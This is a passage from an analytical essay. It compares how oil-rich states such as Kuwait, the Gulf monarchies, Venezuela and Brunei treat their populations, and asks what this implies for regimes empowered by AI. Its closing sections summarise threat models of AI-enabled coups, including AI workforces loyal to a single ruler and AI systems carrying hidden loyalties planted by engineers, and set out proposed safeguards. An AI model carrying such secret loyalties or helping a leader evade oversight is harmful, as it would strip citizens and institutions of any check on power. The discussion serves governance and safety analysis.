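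The government has also revoked citizenship to punish critics. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the government revoked the citizenship of the exiled dissident Fawaz al-Kathiri's 70-year-old father and other relatives. But most of the widows and divorcees weren't a danger to anyone, so silencing opponents can't be the motive for the whole campaign.

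The most likely explanation is that a ruler who wanted more control adopted a nativist programme and could carry it out because parliament was closed. Rent probably mattered mainly by reducing the state's losses from the programme, as DeMeritt and Young argue it does for repression in general. The state lost almost no tax revenue, and foreigners already did most of the work.

Rent may also help explain why other Kuwaitis have protested so little, but fear is at least as good an explanation, since anyone who objects could be next. A historian writing in Jadaliyya warns against the habit of treating Gulf citizens as if they cared only about maximising their share of the oil wealth. Some Kuwaiti politicians campaigned for years to naturalise the Bidoon, even though this would have reduced their own voters' shares.

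### How expulsion improves the average

A government can raise the average welfare of its citizens by expelling the poorest of them. Suppose 80 citizens each receive benefits worth $50,000 and another 20 each receive $30,000, for an average of $46,000. If the government strips the 20 of their citizenship and pays them nothing, the average for citizens rises to $50,000, while the average for the original 100 people falls to $40,000.

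A forecaster should therefore choose the population in advance and track everyone in it, including people who later lose their citizenship. It also helps to estimate who will remain a citizen separately from how the regime will treat its citizens. If a regime has a 90 per cent chance of being generous to its citizens, but only 80 per cent of today's population would still be citizens, a randomly chosen person has a 72 per cent chance of benefiting. The chance may be far lower for someone with a foreign parent or a relative in the opposition.

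## Checking what happens when the money falls: Venezuela and Gulf austerity

Gulf rulers built their welfare states when they had far more oil money than the services cost. A harder test came after mid-2014, when the oil price fell by about three-quarters in 18 months. The monarchies trimmed subsidies and introduced small taxes. Venezuela, which also depended on oil, suffered mass hunger, and about a quarter of its people eventually left.

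### How oil paid for Venezuela's democracy

By the end of the 1920s, Venezuela exported more oil than any other country, but military men ruled it until 1958, apart from three years in the 1940s. In January 1958, protests and a military revolt drove out the last dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez. The main parties agreed to respect election results and share government posts whoever won, and Venezuelans chose their presidents in competitive elections for the next forty years.

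The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), argues that oil made this settlement affordable because the parties could offer welfare to workers, subsidies to business and good pay to the army without taxing any of them heavily. But governments never learned to collect ordinary taxes or refuse demands for spending, so they borrowed when money ran short. By Karl's count, President Carlos Andrés Pérez's government spent more in 1974–79, after the oil price quadrupled, than all Venezuelan governments of the previous 143 years combined. It still ran up a large foreign debt.

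Karl found similar overspending in Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia, which had very different political systems. The sample is small, and Indonesia's economy later did well, so the comparison shows a common danger rather than an inevitable outcome. It helps explain why forty years of elections gave Venezuela so little protection. Venezuela's parties had built their democracy around sharing out oil money, whereas Norway's democracy was already funded by taxes when the oil arrived.

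The oil price weakened in the early 1980s and collapsed in 1986. In February 1989 Pérez, newly back in office, raised fuel prices as part of an austerity programme. Bus fares went up, riots broke out in and around Caracas, and the security forces' response left at least 276 people dead. Three years later an army officer, Hugo Chávez, led a failed coup. By 1998, Venezuela's income per head was lower than it had been twenty years earlier. That December, with oil at about $10 a barrel, Chávez won the presidency in a fair election.

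### Why Chávez expanded welfare

In April 2002 a coup removed Chávez for two days. That December, managers and workers at the state oil company, PDVSA, went on strike to force him out. He dismissed about 18,000 of them, nearly half the workforce, and took control of the company's money.

Chávez's opponents then gathered signatures for a referendum on removing him. In 2003 he launched social programmes called missions, which brought Cuban doctors, cheap groceries and literacy classes to poor neighbourhoods. He said in November 2004 that he had begun work on the missions when polls showed him losing the referendum. He faced a vote more than a revolution, but his account otherwise fits Eibl and Hertog's theory.

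Chávez won the referendum with 59 per cent of the vote. Official poverty fell from over half of households in 2003 to about a quarter by 2012. Measuring from 2003 makes his record look better than it was, because the strike had just wrecked the economy, and the oil price then rose about fourfold.

Alongside the missions, the government punished its opponents. A pro-government legislator published the names of everyone who had signed the petition for the referendum. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched the names to household surveys and found that signers' earnings fell by about 5 per cent relative to those of non-signers.

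Chávez also spent the money that should have maintained the oil industry. Output fell from over 3 million barrels a day in 1998 to about 2.4 million in 2013, and the fund meant for bad years was practically empty. Even with oil above $100 a barrel, the government was borrowing more than a tenth of GDP a year.

### The collapse after 2013

Chávez died in March 2013, and his chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, narrowly won the election that followed. The economy shrank by roughly three-quarters between 2013 and 2021. Prices rose more than a thousandfold in 2018, according to Venezuela's central bank.

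The UN food agency estimated that 6.4 per cent of Venezuelans were undernourished in 2012–14 and 21.2 per cent in 2016–18. In a survey by three Venezuelan universities, 64 per cent of people said they had lost weight in 2017, 11 kilograms on average. *Trends in infant mortality in Venezuela between 1985 and 2016* (Jenny García and colleagues, 2019) estimated 21.1 infant deaths per 1,000 births in 2016, about 40 per cent more than in 2008. When the health ministry published figures in 2017 showing a sharp rise in infant deaths, Maduro dismissed the minister within days. Almost 8 million people had left Venezuela by 2025.

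In 2016 the Venezuelan government began selling subsidised boxes of staples such as rice, pasta and flour through neighbourhood committees called CLAP. Supporters of the ruling party ran the committees and knew who lived in each house. From 2017 the government linked many benefits to a new identity card, the "homeland card". Before the 2018 presidential election Maduro promised cardholders a reward for voting, and the party set up stands near polling stations where voters could have their cards scanned. Many people already feared losing their food, so the party could put pressure on them without seeing their ballots.

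Poverty made this kind of control cheaper. A $20 box of food is worth 2 per cent of a monthly income of $1,000 but twice a monthly income of $10, so a government with very little money can still make people depend on it if it controls the food. Maduro's government also relied on force. In 2018 it recorded 5,287 killings by its own security forces, which it attributed to "resistance to authority".

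Chávez in 2003 and Maduro in 2016 both faced a strong opposition that wanted to remove them. Chávez had rising oil income and expanded services for millions of people, while Maduro had much less money and spent it on rationed food and repression. The comparison isn't a clean experiment because they were different men, but it suggests that rulers who fear the population are generous only when they can afford to be.

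### Price, mismanagement and sanctions

Comparing prices with output helps separate the causes. The output figures below are OPEC's estimates from outside sources. The last column is output multiplied by the price of Brent, the main international benchmark. This overstates Venezuela's income because its heavy crude sells for less than Brent.

| Year | Average Brent price per barrel | Output, million barrels a day | Gross value per day |
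|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $109 | 2.4 | $262 million |
| 2016 | $44 | 2.2 | $97 million |
| 2019 | $64 | 0.8 | $51 million |

Until 2016, Venezuela's oil income fell almost entirely because the price fell. After that, the price recovered by almost half but output fell by nearly two-thirds, so falling prices can't explain the later loss of income.

Other oil exporters faced the same fall in price, so it can't explain why Venezuelans went hungry. The government had no savings and had long set food prices so low that farmers and factories lost money. It also sold dollars cheaply to favoured importers. In the spring of 2016 a well-connected person could buy a dollar for 10 bolivars, supposedly to import food, and sell it on the black market for about 1,000. The central bank printed money to cover the deficit, which led to hyperinflation. Until late 2017 the government kept paying most of its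 foreign bondholders while it slashed imports.

The United States barred new lending to the government and PDVSA in August 2017, and blocked most of PDVSA's oil trade in January 2019. Mark Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs (2019), in *Economic Sanctions as Collective Punishment*, blame the 2017 sanctions for more than 40,000 deaths in 2017–18. They point out that Venezuela's oil output fell at about the same rate as Colombia's until August 2017, then much faster. Their death toll comes from a survey that found 31 per cent more deaths in 2018 than in 2017. But hyperinflation and failing hospitals would have killed many people even without sanctions, and the study can't separate those deaths from the ones sanctions caused.

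Dany Bahar and colleagues reply in *Impact of the 2017 Sanctions on Venezuela* (2019) that food imports had already fallen by 71 per cent between 2013 and 2016. Critics also doubt that Colombia shows what Venezuela's output would have been without the sanctions, because Maduro put a general with no oil experience in charge of PDVSA in November 2017. The economist Francisco Rodríguez partly avoided this problem by comparing producers within Venezuela. Those that had been able to borrow abroad before the sanctions lost more output afterwards than those that hadn't.

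The sanctions therefore didn't start the hunger, but they very probably deepened the collapse and made recovery harder. Their exact share of the damage can't be known, because mismanagement was harming the same oil fields at the same time.

Repression kept Venezuelans from replacing the people responsible. The opposition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in December 2015, but the supreme court blocked almost everything the new parliament tried to do. The next year the authorities stopped a referendum on removing Maduro.

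### Venezuela since January 2026

On 3 January 2026 US forces removed Maduro from power, seizing him in Caracas and flying him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and kept much of the old government in place. In the following months the United States supervised the country's oil sales and eased sanctions, and Rodríguez's government released hundreds of political prisoners.

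Rodríguez said in November that two state funds that receive oil money had spent $14.71 billion on wages and pensions since January, 99 per cent of their payments (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Says Pay Takes 99% of Oil Funds*, 2026). That is about $50 a month for each of roughly 28 million residents. This suggests that a good deal of oil money is reaching households, but the spending figures are the government's own and cover only those two funds.

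Workers remain unhappy with their pay. La Verdad's *Delcy Rodríguez afirma entender reclamos salariales, pero advierte riesgo de hiperinflación* (2026) reports Rodríguez's warning that pay decisions without economic stability would bring back hyperinflation. She has promised a possible scheme for raises before the end of the year, but workers told De Freitas (2026), in *«Si no atajas la corrupción, el dinero no va a alcanzar»*, that the money won't be enough unless the government tackles corruption.

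On 1 December Rodríguez presented a recovery plan to the National Assembly that promises a stable economy and better incomes. Fermin (2026), in *Delcy Rodríguez presentó su plan Venezuela Renace*, describes the government as under US tutelage. Lopez (2026) reports in *Venezuela Unveils Three-Phase Recovery Plan* that the plan also covers rebuilding after earthquakes and restructuring $237.5 billion of foreign debt. The debt is about sixteen times what the two funds paid out between January and November, so creditors will compete with pensioners for the oil money for years. The latest UN child mortality estimates stop at 2024, so they can't show whether the new government has made people healthier.

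### How the Gulf cut back after 2014

Saudi Arabia's oil revenue also fell, and its deficit reached about 15 per cent of GDP in 2015. But it had more than $700 billion in foreign reserves, and spent over a quarter of them by the end of 2016, which allowed it to cut spending slowly.

The Saudi government raised fuel, water and electricity prices from the end of 2015 and introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax (VAT) in January 2018. It tripled the rate in 2020, when oil prices crashed again during the pandemic. The UAE, Bahrain and Oman also introduced VAT, though Daoud notes that Kuwait and Qatar had not done so by 2024. Oman has since adopted the Gulf's first personal income tax. It will take 5 per cent of high incomes from 2028 and affect only about 1 per cent of the population.

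Rulers softened these measures for citizens. The Saudi government began paying cash to low- and middle-income families just before it introduced VAT. Daoud reports that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman presented the new taxes as a way to recover money from foreigners and spend it on citizens' services or salaries. Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices for foreigners only.

In September 2016 the Saudi government cut bonuses and allowances for public employees, who made up most working Saudis, but it restored them the following April, shortly after calls for protests spread online. In January 2018, days after VAT and higher fuel prices took effect, the king ordered an extra 1,000 riyals ($267) a month for public employees for a year. No revolutionary movement threatened the monarchy, so expecting public anger seems to have been enough to make the government back down, at least while it could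 still afford to.

Governments also pushed citizens towards private employers. Saudi Arabia enforces quotas for hiring Saudis, and the UAE fines larger firms that employ too few Emiratis. Unemployment among Saudi citizens fell from over 12 per cent in 2018 to 7 per cent at the end of 2024. A quota works partly like a hidden tax on firms, which pay wages that the state would otherwise have paid.

Surveys in Qatar help show which benefits citizens would miss most. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) distinguishes public goods open to every citizen from private patronage, which goes mostly to the elite and the ruling class. In two experiments, Qataris had to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending, so they couldn't ask to keep everything. A further survey tested which individual characteristics predicted views on reform. The results showed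 that public goods mattered more than patronage for upholding the bargain between citizens and rulers.

If that is right, a Gulf ruler who needs to save money should cut favours to the elite before cutting hospital spending. But survey answers show what people value, not what they would do if they lost it. A ruler may be more afraid of disappointing a relative who commands troops than of disappointing a million patients.

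### Whether new taxes brought more consultation

Saudi Arabia went furthest of the Gulf states in taxing its population after 2014, and it became more repressive. If taxation makes governments consult people, the Gulf states should have become at least slightly more open. In November 2017, two months before VAT began, the Saudi government detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel, and made them hand over assets that it valued at more than $100 billion. The country has held no elections since the municipal elections of 2015.

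Qatar, which had no VAT or income tax on salaries, held its first elections for most of its advisory council in 2021 and abolished them three years later. From 2017, Kuwait's parliament blocked a law that would have allowed the government to borrow. After the emir suspended parliament in 2024, his government passed that law by decree and introduced a 15 per cent tax on large multinational companies.

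This is weak evidence against the idea that taxation eventually leads to representation, because Gulf taxes are small and recent. Foreigners pay much of the VAT, and shops collect it, so the government doesn't have to bargain with citizens for it. But a shortage of rents isn't enough reason to expect a regime to share power. Daoud argues that Middle Eastern governments would rather find new rents, such as land sales, because "it's easier to give up money than power".

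### The 2026 war and the Gulf's money

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has tested the Gulf harder than the 2014 price fall did. About a fifth of the world's oil supply normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the IMF. AFP (2026) reported an IMF estimate that attacks and precautionary shutdowns had cut Gulf output by more than 10 million barrels a day by April. In October the World Bank expected Gulf economies to shrink despite higher oil prices, according to Euronews' *Why higher oil prices are not saving Gulf economies* (2026).

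Saudi Arabia has a pipeline that bypasses the strait, so it could still sell most of its oil at the higher price. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports that output averaged 7.9 million barrels a day in the first nine months of the year, down from 9.3 million, while the price averaged $88.70. The government expects 3.7 per cent more revenue than it budgeted, but its deficit is growing because it is spending more on food stockpiles, support for public service companies and the military.

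The 2027 Saudi budget is worse for citizens. It cuts health and social development by 16 per cent and education by 5 per cent, and reduces utility subsidies, while raising military spending by 3 per cent. Part of the reduction may only reverse emergency spending from 2026. AGSI's *Saudi Fiscal Deficit To Be Larger Than Budgeted in 2026* also notes that the government usually plans to spend less the following year but rarely does. Government debt is still only about 35 per cent of GDP, so Saudi Arabia could afford to avoid these cuts, which makes them better evidence of its priorities than forced cuts would be.

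Kuwait has no pipeline that bypasses the strait, and oil provides over 90 per cent of its government revenue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'No substitute'*. Its budget deficit was already 7.1 billion dinars ($23.1 billion) in the year to March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026), and that year included only one month of war.

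Kuwait plans a deficit of 9.8 billion dinars ($31.9 billion) for 2026–27, on spending of 26.1 billion dinars (about $85 billion), according to Alhurra's *Gulf States Tighten Their Belts*. The country's sovereign wealth fund holds over $1 trillion, enough to cover spending at that level for almost twelve years with no government revenue, provided it could sell its assets at their current value. A Kuwaiti economist told Alhurra that the government could start its cuts with new and nonessential projects and leave salaries and essential services alone.

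Qatar lost much of its income when attacks damaged its main gas plant. According to Alhurra, the government has cut several departments' budgets by up to 30 per cent and foreign aid by about 85 per cent. Foreigners who benefited from that aid cannot threaten the emir. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil* (2026) warns that the war is also straining the reserves that were meant to help the Gulf adapt to lower oil revenues.

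The war has also made politics more restrictive. *Amid Iran War, Gulf Countries Slow the Pace of Reforms* (Yerkes and Hamzawy, 2026) finds tighter control in every Gulf monarchy. *The Iran War Is a Stress Test for Gulf States* (Wehrey and Johnson, 2026) reports 375 arrests in Abu Dhabi by early April and 313 in Qatar by early March, mostly over images of strikes or alleged misinformation. After three weeks of strikes, at least 23 civilians had died in the Gulf, 21 of them noncitizens, though noncitizens are only a little over half the population. Many migrants have jobs, such as construction and delivery, that they can't do from home.

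### Which protections held

The number of citizens who share each barrel of oil explains much of the difference between Venezuela and the Gulf. The calculation below uses output and population before each shock and ignores production costs.

| | Venezuela, 2013 | Saudi Arabia, 2014 | Kuwait, before the 2026 war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrels per citizen per year | about 29 | about 175 | about 610 |
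| Their value at $50 a barrel | about $1,500 | about $9,000 | about $31,000 |
| State savings per citizen | almost none | about $35,000 | about $650,000 |

Even at $50 a barrel, Kuwait's oil was worth more per citizen than Venezuela's would have been at $1,000. Venezuela could never have afforded Kuwaiti welfare, but its people needn't have gone hungry. Neighbouring Colombia had much less oil per person, yet it took in almost 3 million Venezuelans.

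Savings are the clearest protection a government can choose to build. They let the Gulf states cut spending gradually and reverse unpopular measures, and they matter even more when exports stop altogether, as Kuwait's nearly did. But savings protect citizens only if the ruler spends them on citizens, and no Gulf population has a legal way to require that.

Chávez had already weakened Venezuela's courts and taken over the oil company during the boom, so the country's experience doesn't show that democratic institutions fail in a bust. Botswana, whose ruling party gave up power during a slump in diamond sales, is a better test, though a milder one. A forecaster should therefore check the institutions at the end of the boom, not just at the start.

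Rulers' fear of revolt protected people only where the rulers had money to respond with. It probably helped Saudi public employees get their allowances back, but Venezuelans protested in far greater numbers, and their government responded by handing out food boxes and shooting protesters. Bahrain has neither much oil nor large savings, and its rulers have faced an uprising within living memory. In 2018 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait promised it $10 billion to help it avoid a debt crisis, so its citizens' welfare now depends partly on the fears of neighbouring rulers.

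## Deciding which findings carry over to AI-empowered regimes

Gulf rulers can do without their citizens' taxes, but they still need officials, soldiers, foreign workers, foreign customers and usually a foreign power to defend them. An AI-empowered regime might need none of these and might also have far more to spend on each citizen. The oil record can therefore understate or overstate the danger under AI.

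### How close AI is to replacing human work

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and data analysis, that had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. They gave AI agents the same briefs and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model of that name, released in November 2026, did so on 41.3 per cent, compared with 17.9 per cent for its predecessor.

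The 41.3 per cent score applies only to these projects, which exclude physical labour and anything that requires dealing with other people, and someone still has to spot the failures. If a third of a country's paid work resembled these projects, the score would correspond to about 14 per cent of all its paid work. Robots are harder to judge. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a simulated robotics test, up from its predecessor's 27.6 per cent, but a simulation is much easier to handle than a hospital ward or a riot.

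No government is close to independence from human labour, but AI is quickly catching up with people at office work. Governments will probably stop needing citizens for revenue before they stop needing them for armed force, because software can earn money long before robots can patrol a city. During that intermediate stage, a regime would resemble an oil state quite closely, because it would have plenty of income but still need loyal soldiers. The oil record is therefore a better guide to that stage than to whatever follows it.

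### What Gulf governments are doing with AI

The Gulf states are trying to use their oil wealth to become AI producers. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, puts their sovereign wealth at more than $5 trillion and attributes the effort partly to their need for non-oil income.

Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, is building data centres, a business that, like oil, brings in foreign money and needs few local workers. It is adding 84 megawatts of computing capacity with the American chipmaker Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The first customer for its campus at Neom is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026).

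It is still tiny beside oil. The state oil company paid $2.6 billion for 49 per cent of Humain, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). At 2026 prices, Saudi Arabia pumps $2.6 billion worth of oil in less than four days.

The UAE is going further in government itself. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that its cabinet approved a strategy in November for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to transform half of government sectors, services and processes within two years. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) describes the partnerships for training 80,000 federal employees to use AI. The government plans to train these employees, so it evidently expects to keep its officials for now.

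Automating an Emirati official's work needn't end the official's salary, since Gulf governments have long used public jobs to share out oil money. But an official whose work a machine can do has much less power to delay or refuse an order. Toukan also notes that the Gulf states have a record of using technology for surveillance, and that most of their rules on AI are not binding.

### Where the revenue comes from

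Oil states sell to foreigners, so they can grow rich while their own people have little to spend. An AI producer that exported its services would be in much the same position. One that sold mainly at home would seem to need prosperous customers, which might give it a reason to keep people's incomes up.

A ruler who owns the firms gains nothing by giving citizens money to spend at them, which weakens the argument that regimes will support citizens because they need consumers. If a regime gives its citizens $100 and they spend it all on AI services from the regime's own company, the regime gets its $100 back. But if the services took $20 worth of electricity and chips to provide, the regime is $20 poorer in resources than if it had given them nothing. Private firms that sell to households might still lobby against impoverishing their customers. Drago and Laine expect companies and states to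 trade increasingly with each other, in land, energy, computing and robots, and to do without ordinary consumers.

An AI-empowered regime might not need foreign buyers either, if it could use AI to produce most of what it wanted. It would then be less vulnerable to sanctions than any oil state. The record of oil states would understate the danger, because foreign governments would lose one of their few means of pressure.

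Most countries don't have a leading AI company, though. If AI replaced their workers and the profits went to the United States or China, their governments would lose their tax base and gain no rent, so even a government that wanted to look after its citizens might be unable to afford it. The closest oil precedent is Venezuela after its income collapsed.

### Exhaustion and price swings

Drago and Laine are probably right that a regime whose income can't run out would have less reason to school its people. But oil price collapses have done a lot of harm, and a regime with steady AI income could avoid cuts like those the Gulf states made after 2014.

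AI income may not be steady. An oil field can produce for decades, whereas chips go out of date in a few years and a competitor can release a better model at any time. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text), down from $10 for its less capable predecessor. If competition keeps pushing prices down, much of the benefit of AI will go to its users instead of becoming rent for its owners. A regime with a monopoly could keep more of that benefit as rent.

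Under a regime with secure AI income, sudden poverty is therefore less likely than the oil record suggests, and the regime is more likely to stop educating its people. But oil's booms and busts are a fair guide to what a small producer can expect if it rents out computing power in a competitive market.

### Officials and soldiers

The oil record understates the danger here. Many of the shah of Iran's soldiers eventually deserted or refused to fight. Every oil ruler, including those who hired foreign guards, has had to worry that their forces might do the same.

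Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Such a workforce would have no relatives among the protesters, and it could replace officials who object as well as soldiers who refuse to fire. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition could shrink to the few people who control the systems.

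Those few might be dangerous to the ruler. The study also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so an engineer who built such a loyalty into the army's software could pose the same threat as a disloyal general. But fear of a handful of engineers gives the ruler a reason to pay or watch them, not to build clinics for everyone else. The ruler would also need the AI to keep following orders, which no oil ruler has had to consider.

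### Imported labour

Citizens of Qatar and the UAE already live much as citizens of an AI-empowered regime might, because others do most of the work. Their experience shows that people can stay well off for decades after the private economy has largely stopped relying on their labour. This finding carries over well to AI-empowered regimes, and it counts against the view that people who lose their economic value must become poor.

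But most of the Gulf's migrants have no claim on the state beyond their wages, so if AI and robots took over their jobs, they would probably have to go home, and their families would lose the money they send. Gulf citizens have a claim on the state even though their work has little economic value. A forecaster who wants to know how AI will affect people should therefore ask what claim they would have on the regime if nobody needed their work.

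### Foreign protectors

Foreign support has sometimes helped an oil state's people, as when Britain backed a new sultan in Oman, but at other times it has let a ruler ignore them. A leading AI power wouldn't need a protector, so nobody outside could insist that it treat its people better. But a country that imported its chips and models would depend on its suppliers, who could threaten to cut it off.

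Suppliers may not use that power to help the population. Toukan notes that the Trump administration relaxed restrictions on exporting advanced chips to the Gulf, and expects the administration to put little pressure on Gulf governments to use AI responsibly. The record of oil states is a reasonable guide to such client states, but it understates the danger in a country that leads in AI, where a well-meaning outsider would have no leverage.

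### Abundance per citizen

AI could produce far more wealth per person than oil ever has, and this is the main reason to think the oil record overstates the danger. Decent services at $2,000 per citizen would have cost Obiang a quarter of Equatorial Guinea's rents, but they would cost a regime with rents of $400,000 per citizen only 0.5 per cent of its total.

Abundance also makes a selfish ruler willing to pay for smaller gains in security. In the earlier example, with rents of $40,000 per citizen, services had to cut the yearly risk of overthrow by more than 0.5 percentage points to be worth buying. If rents rise tenfold, the threshold falls to 0.05 points. But if automated policing has already reduced the risk to 0.01 per cent a year, no amount of welfare can cut it by that much, and the selfish ruler stops paying. A selfish ruler's treatment of the population therefore depends on whether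 AI does more to raise the value of staying in power or to make power easier to keep.

### Whether fear of revolt would still protect people

Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich rulers expanded welfare when a mass movement threatened to replace them. Drago and Laine give three objections to relying on this under AI:

1. A threatened ruler who builds a welfare state still has no financial reason to invest in people, so the curse isn't really broken.
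2. The concession isn't stable, because the ruler can go back to repression later.
3. AI would let the state detect nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.

The first objection is true, but a patient in a free clinic gets the same treatment whatever the ruler's motive. The record of oil states supports the second less than one might expect, since Oman's clinics outlasted the revolt by half a century. But the sultan could never be sure that another revolt wouldn't follow.

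The third objection is much more serious because it explains why Oman's experience might not be repeated. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how AI that can match skilled people at most mental work would affect the balance between state and society. It uses the idea of a "narrow corridor", from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain it. AI could push a country out of the corridor towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state too powerful for society to resist.

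Several changes could together produce this outcome. Police now usually look through camera footage after someone reports a crime, whereas AI could watch every camera all the time. An organiser can now recruit for months before the police notice, but with AI monitoring they might stop the organiser by the second meeting. If monitoring cost less, the state could also punish small offences that it now ignores. Automated agencies could let a few people make decisions that thousands of officials now make.

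Bullock and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, an "absent Leviathan", in which AI spreads faster among citizens and private groups than within government, and the state loses its authority. People could use AI to hide their money, disguise their identities and organise. Revolts could then become more likely, and rulers might have more reason to share. An absent Leviathan seems less likely where the government controls the data centres and can cut off the internet, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat perfect surveillance as certain.

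Fear has been one of the main reasons for oil rulers' generosity, and AI seems more likely to reduce that fear than increase it. Forecasters should therefore heavily discount Eibl and Hertog's result for regimes with automated forces, but most of it should carry over to regimes that still rely on human soldiers.

### Whether a secure ruler would be generous anyway

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues that rulers would behave better if their power were secure. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that rulers have behaved badly largely because they were competing for wealth or afraid of being overthrown and killed. For example, he says some Russian nobles seem to have exploited their serfs most harshly when they faced financial ruin. He also blames many deaths under dictatorships on bad information, such as the false production figures that Soviet officials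 gave Khrushchev. On his account, a ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI would be safe and well informed, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing.

Herd puts the chance of a good outcome from one person holding such power at 90 to 99 per cent, though he stresses that he is very uncertain and would prefer a safer path. He is mainly concerned with the long run and accepts that the transition could be rough. His argument also requires an AI that reliably does what its owner wants.

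No oil ruler has been as rich or as safe as the ruler Herd imagines, but a few have come partway. Brunei, a small oil state on Borneo, is probably the best test. Its sultan has reigned since 1967. British troops crushed a revolt there in 1962, and Britain still stations a battalion of Gurkha soldiers in the country at the sultan's expense. Brunei has faced no serious internal threat since the revolt, yet its citizens still get free schooling and nearly free health care, and pay no personal income tax. This supports Herd, since the sultan could probably have cut many of these benefits without losing his throne.

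The sultan has been much less generous with freedom. Brunei has held no national election since the 1960s. In 2019 it brought in a penal code that allows death by stoning for sex between men, though the sultan said executions would remain suspended. Herd expects a basically good ruler to allow free speech and thought, but the richest oil rulers haven't done so. In 2011 more than a hundred Emiratis petitioned for an elected parliament with real powers. No mass movement backed them, and the UAE's rulers could easily have ignored the petition, but they jailed several of its supporters.

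Kuwait is the best evidence that a regime may withhold support it can easily afford. Giving 90,000 Bidoon the $30,000 a year that a citizen receives in wages and subsidies would cost $2.7 billion a year, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of the country's sovereign wealth fund. Successive governments have refused to do so for decades. After the emir strengthened his position by closing parliament, he took citizenship away from tens of thousands of other people.

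Rulers of rich oil states have usually looked after the people they regard as their own. The governments of Qatar, Kuwait, the UAE and Brunei have all provided their citizens with decent health care and schools. But these are four hereditary monarchies in small Muslim countries, and three are neighbours that copied one another. A company director or a general who gained control of an AI state might feel no comparable duty to its population.

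### Indifference, rivalry and slow erosion

Critics reply to Herd that a ruler may not care about people he doesn't need. Herd's opponent in a written debate points out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour and took their land, and that King Leopold II treated Belgians well while his agents brutalised the Congolese. Herd answers that greed for land or rubber drove those abuses, and that a ruler with superintelligent AI would have no such motive.

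Equatorial Guinea is a harder case for Herd, because the ruling family neglected the villagers even though it didn't need to take anything from them. The family was much poorer than Herd's imagined ruler, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that a ruler can be rich enough to help and feel no urge to. Good information doesn't guarantee concern either. Maduro dismissed a health minister whose ministry had published accurate figures on infant deaths, and a ruler like him might prefer an AI that didn't report such figures.

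A second reply is that rival rulers would have to spend everything on competing with one another, and those who spent money on ordinary people would lose. This depends on how the cost of supporting people grows. Suppose two regimes each have AI capital worth 100, which grows by 30 per cent a year. If one of them spends 1 a year on its population, it never falls more than about 3 per cent behind its rival, because a fixed cost becomes a smaller share of the capital as the capital grows. If it spends 10 a year, the gap approaches a third. Competition is therefore most dangerous to people early on, when supporting them still takes a large share of AI income.

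The Gulf's rulers have kept their welfare states through decades of competition with each other. But a frightened ruler may cut services to match a rival even when there is no need to, as Saudi Arabia's 2027 budget suggests.

The third reply is that support might erode gradually. Those in power could let people's allowances fall a little each year, find better uses for the money, and come to believe that the recipients didn't deserve it. This reply fits the oil record best. Without a fear of protests, nothing would have forced the Saudi government to restore the allowances it cut in 2016. Small cuts could continue for decades without rulers ever deciding to abandon anyone.

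### Whether a democracy could keep Norway's safeguards

A country that is already democratic when AI makes its people's work unnecessary would have some of Norway's advantages. Parliament could put the state's AI revenue into a public fund, publish the accounts and pay every citizen a dividend. This arrangement could survive the loss of income tax. The experiment in Indonesia suggests that people watch a windfall more closely once they know how the government is spending it, so a free press could partly replace taxation in getting citizens to monitor the government.

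Taxing AI profits would be harder than taxing oil was for Norway. Oil fields can't be moved abroad to avoid a 78 per cent tax, but an AI company might be able to shift its profits or computing elsewhere. Norway claimed its seabed before anyone had found oil there, and democracies that want a large share of AI profits would probably find it easier to claim one now than after AI companies had become the richest institutions in the country.

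The larger problem is making a government leave office after it loses an election. If AI systems did the work of Norway's civil servants, police and soldiers, and obeyed a prime minister who refused to leave, nobody could enforce the constitution. Forethought warns that AI-enabled coups could happen even in established democracies.

A democracy might replace people's power to refuse with technical safeguards. Forethought recommends setting clear principles for how governments use AI and buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single provider can corrupt them all. Bullock and colleagues want institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. A country could, for example, build military systems that reject orders a court has ruled illegal, and require officials from different branches of government to approve any change to those systems. Nobody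 has tried such safeguards against a leader determined to stay in power.

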